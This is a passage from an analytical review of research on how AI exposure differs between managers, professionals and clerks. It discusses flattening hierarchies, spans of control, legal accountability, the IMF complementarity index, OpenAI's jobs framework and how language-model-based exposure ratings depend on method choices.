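A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer managers, because firms that invested in AI also grew. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them middle managers, grows by 10 per cent while the middle managers' share falls from 20 to 19.2 per cent. It now has 211 middle managers. Nobody has lost a post, but promotion has become slightly harder to get because there are fewer middle-management posts per employee.

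Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, counted the layers at more than 3,100 listed American firms between 2016 and 2023. They inferred ranks from the job moves on employees' résumés. If people often go from one role to another and rarely come back, the second role ranks higher, and if they move in both directions, the two roles belong to the same layer. The average firm had ten layers, and firms had fewer after they adopted AI, as the knowledge-hierarchy model predicts. Hierarchies were also flatter at firms that faced greater threats from competitors. Such firms have reason both to buy AI and to cut costs, so competition may explain some of the flattening after adoption.

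More recent figures show that spans of control have widened at some firms but changed little at most firms. Harter reports that in Gallup's surveys, the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. The median stayed at five or six, and the average rose largely because the share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points. If AI were reducing the number of questions that workers in general refer to their managers, the typical manager should have gained direct reports too. The pattern looks more like restructuring at a minority of employers.

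Other surveys measure how common this restructuring is, or how common people think it is. Goldman cites one by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which 41 per cent of 15,000 professionals worldwide said that their company had cut management layers in the previous year. Among managers surveyed by the technology publisher O'Reilly, 29 per cent had more direct reports and 22 per cent had more teams under them. O'Reilly interprets this as a sign that the managers who remain have larger jobs. That is a fair reading, but the survey would have missed managers who had already lost their posts.

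Employers advertised about 42 per cent fewer middle-management jobs in late 2025 than in April 2022, according to data from the labour market firm Revelio Labs reported by Quartz. Measuring from April 2022 exaggerates any effect of AI, because hiring was then at its post-pandemic peak and the decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later. Quartz also names cost-cutting as a motive for removing layers of management, and Harter gives Amazon as an example of a company that has openly linked fewer managers to lower costs.

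Studies of job advertisements as a whole find little sign of an effect from AI. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) found little indication that advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since ChatGPT's release. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in advertisements at firms or in industries that used more AI. However, Liu and Webber counted all advertisements together, so a firm that replaced its advertisements for team leaders with the same number for salespeople would show no change.

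Employers also still want people who can lead. According to Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026), the number of job advertisements listing leadership skills fell by 8 per cent in a year, while the number of other advertisements fell by 20 per cent. The proportion listing these skills rose most for middle management posts, by 3.2 percentage points, and rose more in occupations with high exposure to AI. More than a third of all advertisements now mention leadership, including many for junior jobs, so the figures are better evidence of demand for the skill than of the number of management posts. They are compatible with firms wanting fewer managers and expecting more of each.

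The clearest individual case is the internet company Cloudflare, which cut about 20 per cent of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", meaning middle managers and people in finance, legal work and auditing. He kept the engineers, although software developers score higher for exposure on the ILO index than finance managers or lawyers. The cuts also spanned ranks, since the measurers included both managers and professionals. Goldman notes that changes this large are still rare outside companies that were already advanced users of technology.

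### Authority over people

Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*, reports a survey of 775 leaders in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group. Thirty-eight per cent expected AI to lead to fewer middle managers, and 36 per cent expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. Only 4 per cent expected cuts among top executives. These are forecasts, and the respondents may have been judging their own jobs. Still, top executives decide where their firm uses AI and whose jobs it removes, which gives them protection unrelated to what AI can do. Middle managers usually lack this protection because their authority covers their teams but not those decisions.

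For her, the more relevant question is whether a team needs a person in charge. Harter reports that among employees who strongly agreed that their manager had given them meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were highly engaged in their work, whatever the size of the team. Among the others, one in four was engaged. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy their jobs may judge their managers more kindly. If feedback does matter, the time it takes limits how many people a manager can supervise. Harter suggests a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each person every week. That takes up to 3 hours for a team of six and up to 12.5 hours for a team of 25, not counting the time the manager spends answering questions about the work.

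However, firms can ignore this limit, because the harm isn't immediate when a manager stops talking to her staff. Fortune (2026) describes coaching and mentoring as the first things managers drop when they have twelve direct reports instead of six. The harm appears later, when people leave or never learn to manage. A social limit of this kind therefore doesn't prevent flattening, and a firm under pressure to save money this year may accept the later harm.

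### Who answers for the result

Laws can be a firmer obstacle to automation, and some require a person to make or approve a decision. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine, such as the automatic rejection of a job application. The EU's directive on platform work goes further for people who work through apps, by requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or end their contract or account, although software may still assign and monitor their work.

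These rules protect different people. Sarbanes–Oxley names only two executives, so it doesn't protect a finance manager who prepares the figures. The European rules require a human but don't specify rank, so a firm could have a personnel specialist review rejected applications, provided she has the competence and the authority to change the outcome. Some exposure indices give a job a lower score if it carries responsibility, but a legal requirement protects only the people whose involvement it requires.

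Managers who must by law make certain decisions may still lose their jobs, because AI can let each of them handle many more cases. Suppose a personnel manager reviews proposed dismissals and rejections, and each file takes her half an hour. In a 35-hour week she can review 70. If AI gathers the evidence and sets out the arguments, and this cuts her time to six minutes per file, she can review 350. The law still requires a human decision in every case, but the firm can meet that requirement with a fifth of the managers.

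Farach's model suggests that accountability would limit how many people a manager can manage only if it takes up some of her time for each additional person, as a hearing before every dismissal does. A duty that comes once per project or once per year, such as certifying the accounts, takes time but doesn't by itself limit that number.

The manager may also resist signing quickly, because she would know less about what she was approving and would bear the consequences if it were wrong. How much time she can insist on depends on how strictly courts and regulators judge hurried reviews, and on whether her employer has made clear what she is accountable for. The Conference Board found that responsibility for decisions about AI was often inconsistent or unclear, and advised companies to define who remains accountable for what AI produces.

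Accountability doesn't rise consistently with rank. In many countries, physicians, auditors and pharmacists need a licence to sign for their work. A personnel manager has less protection of this kind from automation, because a firm can legally give its hiring decisions to almost any employee.

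## Relational tasks and adjustments for human involvement

Many people expect relational tasks to protect managers from automation. For example, a personnel manager may try to persuade a good specialist to stay. No law requires a human to do this, but the manager has to work out why the specialist wants to leave, make a credible offer, and avoid annoying his colleagues.

Software may be a poor substitute for a manager in conversations with an employee. Some of what she needs to know is in his tone of voice and their shared history, which nobody has recorded. He may trust her with news of an illness that he would not type into his employer's software. He will bargain more seriously with someone who can keep a promise and be blamed for breaking it. An hour of her time also shows him that he matters to the firm because her time is scarce, whereas a program can hold a thousand such conversations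 at once.

Some of these obstacles will shrink as AI improves. A system might learn from recordings how to read people, but better AI can't supply the attention of a busy human. That attention protects jobs only as long as people care that it comes from a human and employers are willing to pay for it.

### The growing reward for social skills

Employers were increasingly rewarding social skills long before generative AI. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2017) found that occupations requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all American jobs between 1980 and 2012. Wages also grew faster in these occupations. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Growth was particularly strong in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills.

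Deming also compared two groups of workers aged 25 to 33, one that entered the labour market in the mid-1980s and one that entered in the mid-2000s. Social skills were a significantly better predictor of wages and full-time employment in the later group. He explains this with a model in which colleagues trade tasks so that each does what they do best. Social skills make trading easier, and the gains from trading are larger when work is varied. As computers took over routine work, jobs became more varied and firms relied more on teams.

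This history is weaker evidence about AI. Deming argued that computers were poor at social interaction because it depends on tacit knowledge, and programmers don't know the rules behind it. He added that social interaction had proven difficult to automate "at least so far". AI that learns from examples doesn't need programmers to supply those rules, so it may do better.

### Whether relational work rises with rank

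Relational work can explain why managers are safer than professionals and clerks only if managers do more of it. There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. *The Growing Importance of Social Tasks in High-Paying Occupations* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2023) found that tasks requiring social skills have become more important in higher-paying American occupations since 1980, compared with lower-paying ones. But this describes a change over time, and low-paid work may still involve a lot of contact with people.

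In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) used O*NET data to divide each occupation's skill requirements into cognitive, manual and interpersonal shares. The interpersonal share is 0.22 for licensed practical nurses, who are far from the top of the occupational hierarchy, and 0.18 for chief executives. These are shares of each job's own requirements, so executives could still need more interpersonal skill in absolute terms.

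Teachers, care workers and receptionists also spend most of the day with people, but their exposure differs widely. On the ILO index, hotel receptionists score about twice as high as primary teachers, with education managers in between. The difference probably comes from their other tasks, such as a receptionist's bookings and bills. Relational work alone therefore can't produce a gradient in which managers are the least exposed. A personnel specialist who interviews applicants all week does more relational work than a manager who spends the week on budgets.

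### How far AI reaches into relational work

Fan also had the language model GPT-4o judge whether conventional machines and software could do each of 19,200 O*NET tasks without human intervention, and then whether AI could. Occupations that need more interpersonal skill tended to be less exposed to conventional technologies but more exposed to AI, although the pattern for AI was noisier.

Fan suggests that AI can assist with interpersonal work but that the complexity of this work limits full automation. This doesn't quite fit the measure, because GPT-4o was asked about doing tasks without people. Another possible explanation is that interpersonal jobs also include a lot of writing and explaining. For economists, GPT-4o classified explaining the effects of policies to the public as something AI could do, but not supervising research and student projects. Both tasks involve communication, but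 supervision also requires dealing with the same people over time.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared tasks instead of whole occupations. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about meaningful work, such as whether a task helps to build relationships. They then used GPT-4o to simulate workers' ratings of 10,131 tasks. Their main comparison covered 5,528 computer-based tasks, divided into those likely to be exposed to AI and those unlikely to be.

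Tasks likely to be exposed scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while those unlikely to be exposed scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person interaction, building relationships and social connection. Counselling students was among the less exposed tasks, and drafting a basic page layout among the more exposed. The relational tasks were concentrated in social services, education, health care and sales, which include jobs of every rank.

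The result for relational tasks held up when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, but the result for creativity did not. Separately, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found that "thinking creatively" was the most common work activity in a sample of conversations with Claude, accounting for 15 per cent of them.

Ranjit and colleagues, like Webb, measure exposure using patents, so the low exposure of relational tasks could partly reflect what inventors choose to patent.

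The two studies can both be right. Ranjit and colleagues' statistical model controlled for differences between occupations, so it mostly compared tasks within the same job, whereas Fan compared whole jobs. For example, a personnel manager's conversations with staff may be among her least exposed tasks, even though her job as a whole is quite exposed because she also writes policies and reports.

Customer support offers more direct evidence, since agents have to calm and persuade people as well as inform them. Ranjit and colleagues cite research in which generative AI was associated with about 14 per cent higher productivity on average, with less experienced agents resolving about 35 per cent more issues per hour. The larger gain for novices suggests that AI supplied some of what experienced agents had learned about handling customers. However, these are short exchanges between strangers,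 and a person still talks to the customer. They are weak evidence about whether AI could coach an employee for a year or negotiate with a union when past disputes affect the talks.

### The IMF's complementarity index

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) try to account for the need for human involvement when scoring occupations' exposure. They start from the ability score of Felten, Raj and Seamans, which doesn't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. They lower each occupation's score according to its potential for complementarity with AI, which they call θ (theta).

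To calculate θ, they chose 11 of the 57 working conditions that O*NET records, such as how often a job requires public speaking. They grouped these with the education and training the job requires into six components, each scored from 0 to 100. θ is the average of the six scores divided by 100. The table applies the method to a personnel clerk and a personnel manager, using invented scores.

| Component | What it covers | Clerk | Manager |
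|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | 55 | 70 |
| Responsibility | Other workers' results; other people's health and safety | 45 | 65 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical closeness to others | 45 | 40 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors; freedom and frequency of decisions | 60 | 70 |
| Routine | Little automation so far; unstructured work | 55 | 65 |
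| Skills | Education and training required | 40 | 80 |
| θ | Average of the six, divided by 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The adjustment compares θ with its lowest value in any occupation, which is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand:

adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − 0.31)]

Suppose the clerk and the manager both have an exposure of 0.80. The clerk's adjusted exposure is 0.80 × 0.81, or about 0.65, and the manager's is 0.80 × 0.66, or about 0.53. Pizzinelli and colleagues interpret a higher adjusted score as a greater risk of replacement, which would make the manager's risk almost a fifth lower than the clerk's, although AI is equally relevant to the abilities each job requires.

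The adjustment lowers an occupation's exposure score by at most 47 per cent. This maximum applies to oral surgeons, who have the highest θ, at 0.78. For an occupation with the median θ of 0.58, the reduction is 27 per cent.

Before adjusting for potential complementarity, managers are about as exposed as clerical workers. Managers have the highest potential for complementarity, followed by professionals, while clerks' potential is low on average. After the adjustment, clerks have the highest exposure of any major group. Managers' advantage over clerks on this measure therefore comes entirely from the adjustment. Individual occupations can differ just as much in complementarity. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but lawyers have far more potential for complementarity.

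*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), an IMF discussion note, brought this approach to a wider audience. About 40 per cent of workers worldwide, and 60 per cent of those in advanced economies, are in highly exposed occupations, according to IMF slides (2024). Another set of IMF slides gives judges as an example of workers who are highly exposed but shielded. Courts could use AI to summarise evidence, but society is unlikely to let AI pass sentence.

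The index also changes how exposure relates to pay. Among highly exposed jobs in the six countries that Pizzinelli and colleagues studied, those with low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, while those with high complementarity were concentrated among the best paid. If the index is right, the risks of AI are spread more evenly across earnings levels than its benefits.

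### Whether the index assumes its conclusion

The main objection to the index, as to Frey and Osborne's score, is that using it as evidence of protection from automation is circular. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the working conditions they thought would keep people involved, and managers' jobs have many of those conditions, so a high θ for these jobs can't show that employers will keep managers.

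Some of the components also come close to measuring rank. For one, O*NET asks how responsible a worker is for other workers' results, which is practically a definition of management. For another, it asks how much freedom the worker has to make decisions without supervision. A clerk promoted to supervise other clerks would probably score higher on both, regardless of how much of her new job AI could do.

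The choice of relational conditions probably favours higher ranks too. The index counts public speaking but leaves out several other conditions that O*NET records, including dealing with external customers, angry people and frequent conflict. Receptionists and customer service staff would score highly on these. Communication is also one of six components, so a difference of 100 points in it would change θ by only 0.17. The index is therefore a poor test of whether relational work protects people from automation.

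Pizzinelli and colleagues found that professionals were the only major group whose ranking would change much without the skills component. They included it because occupations with long training have more scope to teach people to use AI. But AI can also let people with less training do expert work, as it seems to have done in customer support, and long training would then offer less protection.

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement, and tested whether the results depended on particular choices. When they removed the skills component, professionals fell out of the top half of the ranking, but every other major group stayed in the same half. The two main patterns in the data explained only about 65 per cent of the variation in the six components, so the components did not just duplicate one another. A different formula for the adjustment gave similar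 differences between countries.

They also give the adjustment a weight between 0 and 1 to allow for changing attitudes. A falling weight represents a society becoming more willing to let AI act without a person. With a weight of 0.5, the clerk in the example scores 0.72 and the manager 0.66, which halves the gap to 0.06. They expect the index to become less applicable as AI improves and people come to trust it.

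This is a good reply to the charge that the index depends on one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't answer the objection about circularity. Only evidence on whom employers replace could do that. The index is best read as the claim that, if societies continue to want people in charge of consequential, unstructured work, managers will lose less to AI than clerks will.

Even then, complementarity doesn't guarantee a manager's job. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that workers in highly complementary occupations face worse prospects if they lack the skills to use AI. They also note that AI may let a manager supervise more people, which they expect to raise demand for the workers she supervises. But when each manager can supervise more people, a firm can need fewer managers, as the models of knowledge hierarchies show.

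### OpenAI's framework of necessity and demand

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, also considers the demand for each occupation's output. OpenAI published the framework and sells AI to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that many exposed jobs will be redesigned or grow. Its models also produced the ratings of how much each occupation needs people and how demand would respond to lower prices. Still, Richmond places 42 per cent of American jobs in groups that face automation or possible cuts.

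The framework recognises three kinds of human necessity. A job may need a person because of regulation and accountability, because its value depends on a relationship, or because someone has to act in the physical world. Richmond notes that relational necessity largely reflects what people prefer today. The framework defines it strictly, focusing on care and teaching and excluding a general preference for human contact. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of an online customer service representative, but that many customers still prefer to speak to a person.

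Under this definition, a personnel manager's skill with people would not necessarily protect her. She doesn't care for people or teach them in the usual sense, so she would qualify mainly if the model classified her decisions as accountable judgement. The IMF index, by contrast, counts every face-to-face discussion in her favour.

Even when a job requires a person, AI can reduce the number of people employed in it if demand doesn't grow enough. Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle 25 per cent more cases, and law firms pass on the whole saving by cutting prices by 20 per cent. If clients then want 10 per cent more legal work, firms need 88 per cent as many lawyers as before (1.10 / 1.25). If clients want 30 per cent more, firms need 104 per cent as many.

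Richmond sorts occupations into four groups by combining exposure, necessity and demand. The last two columns show the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could affect, and the share matched by recorded use of ChatGPT for work in late 2025.

| Group | Typical features | Share of US jobs | AI could affect | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | High exposure, weak need for a person, demand unlikely to make up for it | 18% | 90% | 24% |
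| Will reorganise | High exposure, strong need for a person, demand grows too little | 24% | 67% | 15% |
| Grow with AI | High exposure, demand grows enough | 12% | 72% | 23% |
| Less immediate change | No clear outcome yet | 46% | 27% | 6% |

Demand is particularly hard to estimate for managers. The model had to predict how much more of an occupation's output customers would buy if its price fell by 10 per cent. That makes sense for graphic design, which people buy directly, but a firm doesn't buy more personnel management when the price falls, at least not in the way it buys more posters. It needs managers mostly because it has staff to manage, so demand for them depends on what happens to everyone else's jobs.

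Richmond cites the usage data to support the framework, because people use ChatGPT about three times as much in jobs at high automation risk as in those facing less immediate pressure. But recorded use is almost as high in the jobs the framework expects to grow. Most of the variation in use seems to come from exposure. Recorded use is about 26 per cent of what AI could affect in the high-risk group and 22 per cent in the group that will reorganise, so a strong need for a person is associated with only slightly less use.

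Changes in unemployment don't yet match the framework's predictions either. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in the high-risk group, and by the same amount in the groups classed as likely to reorganise or grow. It rose by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change. Richmond assigned unemployed people to a group by their most recent occupation, so these figures leave out anyone who has never had a job, including new graduates who can't find one.

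## What else differs between the ranks

Clerks, professionals and managers also differ in pay, education, industry, physical work and computer use, all of which are related to exposure. Exposure scores also depend on whom researchers count as a manager and how they rate managers' tasks. Two ranks can therefore differ in exposure for reasons that have little to do with rank.

### How the mix of jobs changes the average

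In a hypothetical country, the only professionals are personnel specialists, who score 0.45 on the ILO index, and primary teachers, who score 0.26. Managers in both fields score 0.36. If 80 per cent of the professionals are personnel specialists, professionals average 0.41 and look more exposed than managers. If 80 per cent are teachers, professionals average 0.30 and look less exposed than managers. Changing only the mix of professionals reverses the exposure gradient.

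The gap between the two averages combines a fall and a rise. Moving into management lowers exposure by 0.09 in personnel and raises it by 0.10 in schools. If 80% of the workers are personnel specialists and 20% are teachers, the average change is 0.8 × (−0.09) + 0.2 × 0.10, or about −0.05. If those shares are reversed, it is about +0.06. A statistical model that controls for line of work but estimates a single effect of rank still averages the two changes, so it is better to report them separately.

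The mix of jobs also changes over time. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built an exposure index for British workers from ratings by nine language models. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because the mix of occupations changed, rather than the jobs themselves. A shift like this could move the professionals' average past the managers' without changing the exposure of anyone who stayed in the same job.

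### What to hold constant

Researchers usually hold such differences constant by comparing people or jobs that are alike in those respects. This is appropriate for a confounder, which affects both a person's rank and her job's exposure. But if the difference is a mediator, meaning that rank changes exposure through it, holding it constant removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

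Physical work can be part of how promotion changes exposure, or it can be a confounder. If an hour of desk work in a hospital scores 0.36 and an hour of physical care 0.14 (invented figures, chosen to match the ILO scores), a nurse who divides her time equally between them scores 0.25. If she becomes a manager and works only at a desk, her score rises by 0.11 to 0.36, entirely because she gave up physical work. A study that held physical work constant would find that promotion made no difference. But in a comparison of bricklayers with finance managers, physical work is a confounder, because bricklayers rarely become finance managers and the two jobs would differ in physical work whatever their rank.

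Industry is mostly a confounder, since people usually enter finance or health care before they reach a particular rank in it. Whether to control for education depends on which ranks are compared. Between clerks and professionals, education is almost part of the definition of rank, because ISCO-08 puts professionals at a higher skill level. Comparing only clerks and professionals with the same education would leave mainly unusual cases, such as graduates in filing jobs. Controlling for education makes more sense between professionals and managers, because education usually comes before the promotion to manager and may influence it.

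British graduates are on average 25 percentile points more exposed than people whose highest qualification is from secondary school. When Henseke and colleagues compared people in the same occupation, the gap fell to 2.7 points. Education therefore seems to affect exposure mainly by leading people into different occupations. The design of the index makes this result likely, though, because the language models rated tasks for whole groups of occupations, so scores within an occupation vary only with how important workers say their tasks are.

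Pay is mostly a result of rank, and a raise does not by itself change anyone's tasks. Controlling for pay still distorts the comparison between ranks, because a specialist who earns as much as a manager is unusual. She may have rare expertise or lead a team without the title of manager.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) shows how much controls can matter. Yu combined 21 O*NET ratings, covering hazards, outdoor work, repetition and lack of discretion, into one score for each occupation, with higher scores for worse conditions. Across 736 American occupations, being one standard deviation more exposed to language models was associated with a score 0.343 standard deviations lower. Controlling for physical demands such as climbing, kneeling and standing reduced the difference to 0.093. Also controlling for pay and the preparation each job requires left it at 0.095, with a confidence interval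 that included zero.

The control for physical demands thus removed nearly three quarters of the association. Yu warns that nobody has established that the control variables are confounders. Physical demands overlap with the conditions in the score, so controlling for them may remove some of what the score was meant to capture, and the drop does not show that physical work was the real explanation. The result also depends on the exposure measure. With the ability score of Felten, Raj and Seamans, a difference of 0.186 remained after all the controls, and its interval excluded zero.

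Yu also compared occupations only within the same US major group. A study of rank could not use this control because it would compare managers only with other managers. Management and office support are separate major groups.

Higher rank brings more discretion, and Yu found that more exposed occupations restricted workers' discretion less, by 0.334 standard deviations. Their association with repetition was weak. Discretion, which the IMF index treats as a protection, therefore goes with higher exposure before any adjustment. This comparison did not control for physical demands, so it may partly reflect differences between desk jobs and manual jobs.

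Rank can also affect actual use of AI through a person's influence at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, in which 12 per cent used generative AI for their jobs. People in more exposed occupations used it more. The link was stronger for workers with higher education, more abstract tasks or more say in workplace decisions, and in countries where more people regularly use computers at work.

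Managers usually have more say because of their rank, so having more say is a mediator of rank's effect on AI use. Gender is more likely to be a confounder. Henseke found that women used AI less than men, especially in the most exposed occupations. If men hold more of the management posts, this gap will make managers' AI use look higher even if rank itself has no effect.

Professional and office jobs are often both exposed to AI and easy to do from home, so a change in remote hiring can look like an effect of AI on those ranks. Henseke and colleagues compared British job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release, using each of the nine models' ratings in turn. With all nine sets of ratings, advertisements shifted away from more exposed occupations. When the researchers allowed jobs that people can do from home to follow their own trend, seven of the nine sets showed the opposite,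 and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

### Who counts as a manager

An employer may call someone a manager to impress clients, or because a title costs less than a pay rise. US employers have another reason to create salaried managers, because they don't have to pay overtime to those who meet certain tests of pay and duties. A "recruitment manager" who manages nobody may do the same work as a personnel specialist.

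How inflated titles affect the figures depends on how researchers assign scores. If they score people by their own tasks, inflated titles make the ranks look more alike. For example, if 100 real personnel managers score 0.36 and 25 specialists with managers' titles score 0.45, the average for all 125 is about 0.38, and the gap between the ranks shrinks by a fifth. If researchers use a single score for each occupation, the group averages don't show the problem, because each of the 25 specialists receives a manager's score, which is too low for her work.

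Owners of small shops are also hard to classify. An owner may serve customers, fill shelves and do the accounts, with one employee or none. She has full authority over the business but hardly anyone to manage. The British classification counts her among managers and proprietors, while ISCO-08 counts shopkeepers among sales workers. In a country with many small shops, managers' work could therefore look much more hands-on under the British classification than under ISCO-08.

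In American data, the major group for managers also excludes many people who have just begun to lead others. Under the US rules described earlier, neither a specialist who leads other specialists nor a supervisor of clerks belongs to it. Its members have usually moved up at least one step further, so comparing major groups provides little evidence about the most common first promotion. The comparison may also understate how much specialists and managers differ, because the specialists' group includes team leaders who already do some managing.

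### How much to count tasks that need more software

Even when researchers agree on who the managers are, the order of the ranks can depend on one number in the scoring rule. Eloundou and colleagues score exposed tasks 0.5 instead of 1 if they need further software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) examine what happens when this number, here called *d*, takes other values. If *d* is 0, only what a model can do with ordinary tools counts, and if *d* is 1, software that nobody has built yet counts as much as software people already use.

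A hypothetical clerk spends 60 per cent of her time on tasks that a model alone could speed up and 20 per cent on tasks that it could speed up only with additional software. If *d* is the weight given to the second group, her exposure is 0.6 + 0.2*d*. Her manager spends 10 per cent of his time on the first group and 75 per cent on the second, so his exposure is 0.1 + 0.75*d*.

| Value of *d* | Clerk | Manager |
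|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The manager is far less exposed than the clerk at *d* = 0 and slightly more exposed at *d* = 1. The order reverses only above about 0.91. At the usual value of 0.5, the manager is still less exposed, but the gap is less than half what it is at *d* = 0. Real managers' work may well follow this pattern. Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters examples of software-dependent tasks, including searching a firm's internal records and handling work that needs formal approvals, both of which are common in management. When a firm connects AI to its records and approval systems, such tasks no longer depend on future software, and the manager's exposure rises whatever value of *d* is used.

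Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right value, because it expresses how much a possibility that has not yet been realised should count today. That depends on the purpose of the score. Someone deciding whom to retrain this year might choose a low value, while a specialist planning the next twenty years of her career should probably choose a high one.

Seven openly available language models rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. The models received recent news and research about AI, along with survey data on working conditions. They had to divide each task into parts and base the rating on whichever parts took most of the time. They rated 12 to 24 per cent of tasks as needing further software or image capabilities, compared with 41 per cent in the older ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

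The choice of *d* therefore affects the older ratings more than the new ones. As *d* goes from 0 to 1, the number of Americans in occupations that score above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million under the older ratings, and from 13.9 million to 48.7 million under the new ones. The choice of *d* can also change the order of occupations. In a second version of their index, the researchers weighted the seven models to fit records of Claude use. This version's ranking correlates with the older ranking at 0.92 when *d* is 0.5, but at only 0.54 when *d* is 0.

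Mouchel and colleagues report average exposure for five wage groups, each with about a fifth of American workers. These figures use a *d* of 0.5.

| Wage group | Eloundou and colleagues | New ratings | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest paid | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Highest paid | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

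Exposure rises with pay in every column. At the top of the pay scale, however, whether the share of workers in highly exposed occupations (those scoring above 0.5) rises or falls depends on the ratings. Between the fourth group and the highest-paid group, it falls from 41 to 34 per cent under the older ratings but rises from 31 to 38 per cent under the fitted ratings.

Wage groups are a poor substitute for ranks. Changes in the scores of broad occupational groups are more informative about the lower step of the hierarchy. The fitted version raises the score for business and financial operations from 0.52 in the older ratings to 0.55, while office support has one of the largest falls. Both changes weaken the claim that professionals are safer than clerks.

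The new ratings may not be more accurate. The seven models are much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they assessed, and Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the ratings too conservative. No independent group of people has checked them.

### Vague tasks and disagreement between raters

The upper ranks may differ little in the index by Henseke and colleagues. The nine language models rated 44 general work activities, such as solving problems or reading long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations. Each rating was an estimate of the probability that AI, alone or with further software, could save at least a quarter of the time spent on the activity. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important 5,784 British workers said each activity was in their jobs, and ranked the workers by exposure.

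Higher managers, professionals and technicians were on average at the 69th percentile, and lower managers, associate professionals and clerical workers were at the 65th. Two of the nine models reversed this order, though by less than a percentile point. All nine put both groups far above skilled trades, personal services and sales, at the 29th percentile, and operatives and elementary workers, at the 14th.

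Managers are in both of the top groups, so the four-point difference is not strictly a comparison of ranks, and it does not compare managers with professionals. Clerks make up only part of the second group and could be considerably more exposed than the associate professionals in it. The most exposed single occupation was research and development manager, which contradicts the idea that all managers are relatively safe. But the survey included only 18 of these managers, and their position by exposure ranged from first to eleventh across the nine models.

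The models' exposure scores differed much more in level than in how they ranked jobs. The proportion of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent across models. The percentage of managers classed as "highly exposed" may therefore depend more on the language model used than on the managers' work. Henseke and colleagues use percentile ranks for this reason.

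Vague task descriptions make managers particularly hard to rate. "Problem solving" could mean calculating a staffing budget or resolving a conflict between a team and its leader. The nine models received a description of the occupational group, but the same description covered personnel managers and many other kinds of corporate manager. The 44 activities also cover only about a third of working hours on average, so using the index means assuming that the rest of the job is similarly exposed.

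The rating method affects how a vague task is scored. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, the models could split their answer between categories, so a planning task rated half fully exposed and half not exposed scores 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues required a single label, so their raters had to decide which part of a task takes longer. Under their instructions, preparing material for a meeting could count as fully exposed, while running a meeting that depends on personal interaction would not. A manager's task that combines the two can score 1 or 0, depending on which part the rater thinks takes longer.

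Averaging several models reduces their individual errors but leaves any mistake they share. Henseke and colleagues point out that language models were probably all trained on the same public discussion of AI and work. If that discussion exaggerates how hard managers are to replace, all nine models may repeat the error, and their agreement will wrongly look like evidence for it.

### Whose conversations the platforms record

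Records of actual use avoid some of these problems, but one company's users are not a representative sample of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the workforce with the occupations that Anthropic's researchers matched to Claude conversations, using Claude figures from February 2026. It also compares both with a national survey of workers from late 2024, which covered generative AI from any company.

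| Major group | Share of US workforce | Share of consumer Claude use | Share of business Claude use | Workers who used AI at work in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 45.2% |
| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| Computing | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| Office support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

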